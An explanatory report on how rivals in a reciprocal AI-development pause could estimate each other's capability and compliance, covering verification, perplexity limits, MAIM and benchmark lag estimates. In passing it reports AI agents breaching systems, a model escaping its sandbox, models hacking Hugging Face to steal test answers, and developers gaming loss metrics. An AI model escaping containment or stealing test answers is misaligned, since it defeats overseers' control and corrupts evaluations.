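# Intelligence Estimates of Rival AI Capability in Reciprocal Pause Decisions

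## What a reciprocal pause asks of an intelligence estimate

A reciprocal pause is a halt or slowdown in AI development that each party keeps only while it believes the others are keeping it. The parties might be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states, chiefly the United States and China. Reciprocity matters because a developer that stops alone falls behind rivals who continue, so even people who would like everyone to slow down have a reason not to go first. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if neither does.

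A reciprocal pause could begin at once or wait for a trigger, an agreed condition that obliges a party to act, such as a rival reaching a certain capability level or pausing its own work. In either case, each party has to judge whether its rival has stopped and, if there is a trigger, whether the trigger has been met. The rival may not help and may have reasons to mislead, so the result is an estimate, a judgment from incomplete evidence with its uncertainty stated.

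A party must judge separately whether a rival has reached the capability level that triggers a pause and whether it has stopped, because a rival can reach that level and keep going, or stop well short of it. A rival reaches the level only once, but the party must keep judging whether the rival has stopped for as long as the pause lasts.

### Two developers, eight months apart

Suppose a developer called Alder leads another called Birch by eight months, so that Birch's best model today matches the best one Alder had eight months ago. (The developers are invented, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says Chinese models trail the most capable models in existence by about that much.) They agree that both will stop training stronger models once Birch reaches Alder's current level, and that each will keep to the pause as long as the other does. If both continue at their present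 speed and nobody misjudges anything, they will stop in eight months with Alder still eight months ahead.

A false alarm is a mistaken conclusion that a rival has reached a trigger or is still developing. If Alder's analysts conclude after four months that Birch has reached the trigger, when Birch is only halfway there, Alder stops. Birch continues for another four months, as it is entitled to, and Alder's lead is down to four months when the real pause starts. A miss is a failure to notice that a rival has reached a trigger or is still developing. If Alder notices four months late that Birch has reached the trigger, it keeps training during months when it had promised to pause. Its lead grows to twelve months, and Birch may not believe that this was an oversight.

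Once both have paused, the same errors do different damage. In a false alarm, Alder might mistake ordinary customer traffic at Birch's data centers for a training run and resume its own work. Birch then sees a real violation and resumes too, so the pause ends even though nobody had cheated before Alder's mistake. In a miss, Alder stays paused because it doesn't detect that Birch is training in secret. Eight months later Alder has lost its lead, and from then on Birch has the strongest model because it broke the deal.

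Alder can reduce both errors only by getting better evidence. If it simply acts on weaker evidence, it will miss less but raise more false alarms. The calculation also makes Alder's position look better than it is, because it assumes that Birch progresses at a constant speed. If Birch's models took over much of its research, the eight months might shrink to two.

### Capability, activity and intention

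Capability is what a rival can do, activity is what it is doing, and intention is what it intends to do. A trigger set at a level of performance concerns capability. Whether a rival has stopped is a question of activity, and whether it will stay stopped depends largely on intention. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others. For example, an idle data center could belong to a developer that has given up a project, is waiting for new chips, or plans to restart in the spring.

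OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rival has paused, even when the company talks about its pauses. Axios reported that in July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause model training. On 18 August Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. OpenAI has since dated a pause in training and testing its most capable models to September, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. These accounts may describe several pauses or the same one. By 11 September OpenAI had also launched a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and Altman was telling staff that it might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, as Siddiqui (2026) recounted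 in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A competitor that watched only product launches would have concluded that OpenAI was working at full speed, while one that read only the statements would have concluded that it had stopped, without knowing for how long.

States face the same problem with more at stake. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long period before artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks), when states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent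 may feel it has to strike first. If Brundage is right, a false alarm could start a war as well as end a pause.

Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be steadier, because it would shorten the ambiguous period. A pause would lengthen that period, so by this argument it helps only if it brings enough transparency to make up for the extra time. Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the hazard, because competition leads firms and governments to cut corners on safety. The disagreement depends partly on how well rivals could observe each other during a pause.

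### Estimates from outside and checks by consent

A state can find out what a rival is doing in two ways. It can watch from outside with national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, and add what it learns from spies, customs records and published models. Or the rival can agree to verification and let inspectors in.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that requires the data center owner's consent. Network taps on every wire between the data center and the outside world compute hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of everything that passes. The inspecting side keeps the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them. The owner must then send that data to a secure facility, which checks it against the work the owner declared without showing the inspectors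 its contents. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The owner also has to allow the taps, store the data and accept physical monitoring of the building. The design does not address undeclared computing power, so it covers only data centers that the inspectors know about.

Because of that last limit, outside estimates are still needed even when a rival consents to verification. IFP argues that a party can trust verified data centers only if it is confident that the rival has no large unreported ones. It wants US intelligence agencies to look for them, much as they track nuclear material in support of international inspectors. Outside estimates may also have to stand in for verification altogether. By some optimistic measures, IFP says, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and if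 governments need a deal before that work matures, the agencies will probably have to play a large part in certifying compliance. Even if verification matures, governments may be slow to consent to it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so effective monitoring would intrude on a state's military and economic secrets.

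How much an estimate has to establish depends on what "pause" means. IFP proposes pacing, in which a US government testing institute, advised by the companies, would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. Past a threshold, developers would have incentives to move chips and researchers into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Pacing is less restrictive than a halt but far harder to check from outside, because the data centers would keep running and the analyst would have to work out what they were being used for. IFP concedes that without better verification technology, pacing might amount to pausing in practice.

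### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence agencies have the widest means of estimating a rival's capability and the longest record of doing so. That record includes the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s, when American estimates greatly overstated Soviet forces. IFP wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads, computer systems and chip companies. It hopes for warnings of when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk and where somebody is violating a commitment on managing risk, which closely match the two questions of a pause. Its call for a single organization devoted to Chinese technology suggests that the present effort is scattered, though outsiders cannot see the classified part.

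Government testing institutes measure what models can do. The main ones here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. IFP proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and placing its staff inside American AI companies. Washington would learn a good deal about American AI this way. Without the intelligence agencies' help, CAISI probably knows little about a Chinese laboratory beyond the models it releases.

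Independent research groups such as Epoch AI and METR publish their measurements, so both parties to a pause can look at the same numbers. That does not guarantee agreement, even about published models from a company that discloses a fair amount about itself. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a new and higher trend in AI capability, IFP notes, while Epoch's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

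Finally, firms routinely assess their competitors, and they would have to do so in a pause among companies. They understand the technology as well as anyone, but a firm that wants to resume has an interest in finding that someone else has already resumed.

### Proposals and talks, 2025–2026

JD Vance, the US vice president, raised the problem in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which Cankaya and colleagues quote. Vance said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because if the United States paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He feared that Americans would end up living under Chinese-controlled AI, which is roughly how Washington would see the result of a miss. Because no pause was in force, he was asking about Chinese intentions, which satellites could not have shown. During an actual pause, much of his question would be about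 Chinese activity, which can leave evidence.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) puts the number of signers at 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building their successors, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).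 Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The labs would then not have to rely on their own estimates of one another. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the labs, in a letter, to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

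On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. As Constantin summarizes it, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. They do not say what the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which a competitor could hardly judge from outside because the laboratory may never release the models.

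So far there is less to verify between governments. At a White House summit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence". But the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" throughout, as shown in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which reproduces both versions. The difference is harmless in a communiqué, but a trigger for a pause would need both sides to mean the same thing by its terms. In mid-November, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

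Shortly after Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump opposed global AI rules at the same gathering, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The dialogue may still help estimators. Former US officials argue in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

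## What can be seen from outside when a developer pauses or reaches a trigger

Two AI companies held back different kinds of work in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation, from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. But in that essay Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He evidently doesn't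 regard a delayed training run as a pause, though a rival government might.

Before anyone can look for a breach, the parties have to specify what must stop. "Pause" could mean no new large training runs, no internal use of stronger models for research, or no new releases.

| What has to stop | What an outsider might see if it stops | What else would look like stopping | What would look like a breach but isn't one |
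|---|---|---|---|
| New large training runs | Less heat and electricity use at the largest data centers | Maintenance, a wait for new chips, or a move to rented computers abroad | Heavy customer demand, or large safety experiments |
| Internal use of stronger models for research | Very little; perhaps slower improvement months later, or an insider's report | Departing researchers, or a research idea that failed | Progress that came from people's own ideas, or late publication of work from before the pause |
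| New releases | No new models on sale or available for download | A decision to keep new models in-house, or too few chips to serve customers | An old model under a new name or at a lower price |

Large training runs leave the most physical evidence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out that satellites can spot cooling equipment and infrared sensors can pick up the heat of the chips. An observer who knows how much electricity a data center draws can roughly estimate how many calculations it performs, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. A violator could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, or hide the data center inside a power plant.

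Even perfect readings of a data center's electricity use would not answer the main question, which is what computation the chips are doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes this limit in tamper-detecting power meters, which the data center's owner would have to accept. Satellites provide much poorer data than on-site meters.

How a developer divides its compute internally is even harder to see from outside. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an illustrative company that spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. In their slowed-down version, capabilities research gets 19 percent and customers get 51 percent. Idle capacity is 7 percent in both versions, so an observer who measured only electricity would hardly notice that most of the research had stopped. Larsen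 and Dean propose that companies disclose the split and an independent auditor check it, so that outside observers would not have to work it out themselves.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Releases are the easiest activity to observe, but a lack of releases is weak evidence that a developer has paused. A chart of model capabilities that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the figures. A rival that judged Anthropic by its releases would have underestimated it even while the company was launching products. If Anthropic had launched nothing since the summer, the rival might have concluded that it had stopped developing models.

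Outside observers can also mistake commercial trouble for strategy. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because demand for its new Astra model had strained its compute. An observer could conclude that the company was slowing down, or that it was moving chips from customers to a big training run.

Outsiders learned of the autumn pauses because the companies disclosed them. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in late September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Amodei's disclosure on 30 November, when the delay may already have lasted weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An intelligence agency that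 needed two months to detect a six-week delay would not notice it until after it had ended.

### Yardsticks for a trigger

A trigger needs a number, or at least a test that both sides would score the same way. Benchmark scores are the easiest to get, because anyone can run a benchmark on a released model, but outsiders can't run one on a model that its developer keeps private.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has a physical footprint, but it is a loose guide to capability. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice, a hundred thousand chips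 would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. To detect such a run, an observer would have to notice a month-long change in how a data center that is busy all year is being used.

The speed of AI research arguably matters most in a pause, and it is the hardest of these to measure from outside. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much research there had sped up.

That leaves perplexity, the text-prediction score that Altman and Brockman suggested, on which lower is better. A tester takes a passage the model has not seen and records, at each point, the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as though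 it were choosing among four equally likely options.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and the loss had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. This range is so narrow that a small difference in how two companies run the test could look like a year of progress.

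### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He proposed common limits, as Altman and Brockman did eight days later. His would be based on perplexity and other measurements, and developers would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior to an agreed standard. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. In a reciprocal pause that would be an advantage, since competitors would otherwise have to guess.

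*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several weaknesses that Pachocki conceded. Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he found it inadequate as the basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss,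 about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to a wider gap between GPT-4o and o3, which has roughly the same loss but scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains in its summary of Kaplan's argument.

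Perplexity is a seriously flawed indicator of whether a developer has paused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's perplexity chart. An intelligence analyst who knew the exact perplexity of both models could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had paused development between them.

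Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the gap using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Among models built to reason at length, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

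Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do once the limit was in force. At almost no cost, they could adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to every Z in the test passage, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this quickly, but a change in how the model divides text into fragments might be much harder to judge, because companies also make such changes for legitimate reasons.

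Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. It would certainly be less visible, since perplexity doesn't measure progress made at that stage. Besides loss, he would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that his post also mentions outside checks, by independent testers and by evaluators working inside the companies.

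### What a rival state could check without access

A foreign government acting alone can observe very little of this. It can measure perplexity on open-weight models, as Ivanov did, with results that depended little on the choice of text. Access to open weights favors Washington, because many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Beijing cannot do the same with the leading American models, because their developers sell access to the finished product, while perplexity in Pachocki's sense describes the model as it was after pretraining. Neither government can test a model that the other side's developers have not released.

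OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so outsiders can't recompute either company's published scores or compare the two curves. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared test for all the leading companies. The companies would still have to let that party run it, and Pachocki's essay doesn't name anyone to do so.

Alder and Birch, the invented developers, agreed to stop once Birch catches up with Alder's present level. If the trigger is a loss of 0.76 and Birch reports 0.78, Alder has to take Birch's word for it, and Birch has an incentive to report too high a number so that it can go on training. Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit because they think people would probably notice egregious cheating and could improve the standard over time. That is a reasonable assumption among American companies whose staff talk to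 one another and change jobs, but it looks much weaker between the United States and China.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The fullest public argument about observing a rival's AI progress concerns sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to wreck the project, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by missile. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states cannot see each other's progress well enough for this to work. A pause depends on many of the same observations, though his points do not all apply to it equally.

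Arnold argues that states would mostly watch proxies such as compute, chips and data centers, and could miss a rival pulling ahead through better algorithms, architectures or use of data, as DeepSeek's surprise of January 2025 suggested. American analysts might also make the opposite error, seeing China stockpile advanced chips and inferring a dash for superintelligence when the chips were for a national cloud computing service. Hendrycks and his co-authors had foreseen some of this, and wanted states to learn to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use" and to watch what a rival's scientists were doing as well as its hardware. Arnold doubts that either government would draw the distinction accurately and in time.

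The problem of proxies applies fully to a trigger based on capability. It is somewhat less severe when judging whether a rival has stopped, because hardware at least limits how much secret training is possible. A mistake there would also usually do less harm, because a government that wrongly ends a pause can offer to restore it, but it cannot undo the bombing of a data center.

Arnold also worries that if a breakthrough took days, a rival would have no time to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage and, later, on AI-assisted verification, but Arnold thinks both may be too slow. He is probably right about a capability trigger, since Birch could jump past the agreed level between two of Alder's assessments. A ban on large training runs gives the observer a better chance of detecting a violation, because the runs take weeks and happen before the advance. That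 advantage may shrink as the pause goes on. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

Arnold's third point is that the work is dispersed. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some with several sites, and considers Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted verification to help when development needs less centralization. Arnold answers that the tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. A pause between states faces much the same difficulty, and rented data centers in third countries make it worse. A pause among a few named companies requires searching fewer places, but it leaves everyone else free to continue.

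Finally, spying can itself cause escalation. The access that shows how far a rival has got may also let the spy steal the work, so each side has reason to treat monitoring as theft. A pause differs most from MAIM in what developers want their rivals to believe. Under a threat of sabotage, a developer close to a breakthrough wants to look weak, and Arnold expects it to spread disinformation. In a pause, a developer that has really stopped wants its rivals to know it, because they will resume if they doubt it. The parties could therefore agree to leave some forms of observation alone, though no government is likely to tolerate someone copying its model weights. Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments like those in the START nuclear treaties, under which each side undertook not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

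## Estimating capability from released models

Released models are the most accessible evidence of what a rival can do, because anyone can test them, but the scores are hard to turn into an estimate. In December 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing institute, published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 93 percent to GPT-5's 92, but was far behind on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, scoring 40 percent to GPT-5's 74. CAISI didn't say how many months behind these results put Moonshot.

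Analysts usually want a single figure for lag, the number of months by which one developer's models trail another's on a stated measure. CAISI had a method for calculating this figure by May 2026.

### From test scores to months

CAISI (2026) applied item response theory, a method from exam design, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time.

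Software then finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures, which here covers 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It rates a task as difficult if nearly every model fails it, and a model as capable if it solves difficult tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and under this formula they equal *e* raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, the task's difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities. CAISI scales its scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

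V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Because the odds of solving a task rise threefold per 200 points, the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a certain task 20 percent of the time, its odds are 0.25. GPT-5.5's odds on that task are then about 3.1, a success rate of about 76 percent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes the scale as tenfold per 400 points, which multiplies the odds by 14 and gives 78 percent. The difference is due only to rounding.

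GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro look closer than this over a whole test, because both solve the easiest tasks and neither solves the hardest. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

CAISI measures the gap in months by finding when American models had reached the Chinese model's score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, eight and a half months later. CAISI also draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead.

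The statistical error in this estimate is small. CAISI's 95 percent confidence interval for V4 Pro is plus or minus 28 points. If the best American score rose from about 800 to 1260 in eight and a half months, it gained about 54 points a month, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks of progress. Choosing different tests can change the estimate by several months.

### Rival estimates in spring 2026

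Several other estimates were circulating at about the same time. DeepSeek gave one for its own models. Epoch AI, an independent research group, had published two averages, one comparing open-weight and closed models and one comparing Chinese and American models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compared the two countries' models on a leaderboard. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covered 17 benchmarks.

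| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro and American models, on tests CAISI chose in advance | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek's scores, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
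| Epoch AI | The best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| Stanford | The best Chinese and best American models on a leaderboard | 2.7 percent |

Most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the tests used. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, and it scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a set of graduate-level science questions. When both models score near the maximum, a test can show little difference between them. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. On CAISI's hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32 and GPT-5.5 scored 71, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the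 tasks.

The secrecy of test questions can't fully explain V4 Pro's poor results. PortBench is private and the ARC-AGI-2 set is nearly private, so a developer can hardly have trained on their questions, but V4 Pro did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. DeepSeek's report left out the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, whereas CAISI had committed to its list of tests before it saw any results.

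*How far behind are open models* gives broader evidence that test secrecy matters. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 40 percent, and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Open-weight models took about twice as long to catch up on private tests as on public ones, probably because their developers train toward the public ones, deliberately or not.

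The private figure also has problems. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI also had access to one of the supposedly private tests, which may have inflated its models' scores. Even so, the private figure is the better guide for a pause. A rival would worry about a model's ability to solve new problems, and no developer can use a published test to prepare a model for those.

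CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and that of Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. CAISI rated its overall capability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

CAISI changed its tests between May, when it reported a gap of eight months, and July. The July results omit abstract reasoning, which had been one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. The two estimates suggest that the gap narrowed by a month every month. China may have been catching up, but the change in tests could also account for some or all of the narrowing.

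### Epoch's four months and 8 points

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI and CAISI nearly agree on V4 Pro, the model CAISI tested. Epoch AI scores V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150, which also puts V4 Pro more than eight months behind. Epoch AI's shorter average lag follows whichever open-weight model was best on each day, which in late April was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.

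Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, but these two figures are hard to reconcile. By its own measurements, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

The discrepancy arises from how Epoch defines catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch repeatedly draws random samples of its benchmark results and recalculates the index from each. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, even if the closed model scores higher in all the rest. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would be six months. The remaining one-month discrepancy is within the margin of error, because Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the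 gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and a 7-point gap corresponds to exactly six months.

Epoch's rule is a reasonable way to judge whether two models clearly differ, but it would make a poor trigger. If Alder and Birch used it to decide when Birch had caught up with Alder, the trigger would tend to go off about two months early, even if every test score were correct. A rule that required Birch to be clearly ahead would go off late. Neither version is a mistake, so the parties would have to write the one they chose into the agreement.

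Epoch AI's seven-month average lag for China counts scores within one point as equal and covers nearly three years, during which the lag ranged from four to 14 months. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average is useful background, but its data stop around the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the lag in spring 2026.

Stanford's figure measures a gap in leaderboard ratings, not time. On leaderboards of this kind, people choose between two anonymous answers, and the best models have ratings of around 1,500. A lead of 2.7 percent is then about 40 points, and under the usual formula people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the organizers added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though the votes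 were the same. Such a leaderboard also rewards answers that people like, which may have little to do with whether a model can break into a network.

### Points or months

A gap is easier to grasp in months than in points, but how much capability a month represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. Before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year, so a gap of 8 points would have equaled 16 months. At the current pace, it equals seven months.

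During a pause, a lag in months can be badly misleading. Suppose Alder stops at 160 points on Epoch's scale, perhaps because of a false alarm, while Birch is at 152 and gaining 14 points a year. Alder had been gaining at the same rate, so it passed 152 about seven months before it stopped, and Birch is seven months behind. Three months later, Birch has reached 155.5. Alder passed that score about four months before it stopped, so Birch is still seven months behind. The lag is still seven months on the day Birch draws level, even though the gap in points has fallen steadily from 8 to zero. An agency that briefed its government only in months would report no change until Birch had caught up.

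*How far behind are open models* draws a related distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking lags. A published lag is backward-looking, since it gives the age of the closed models that today's best open ones match. Alder and Birch's agreement needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long Birch will take to reach Alder's current level. The two are equal only if Birch keeps improving as fast as Alder did. An analyst has to forecast the forward-looking lag because nobody can measure it until Birch reaches that level.

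### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored close to the top on general measures. Epoch AI gives it 157.3 points, and at the time only OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that scored higher. OpenAI had first passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted 95 days since a closed model first matched K3's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

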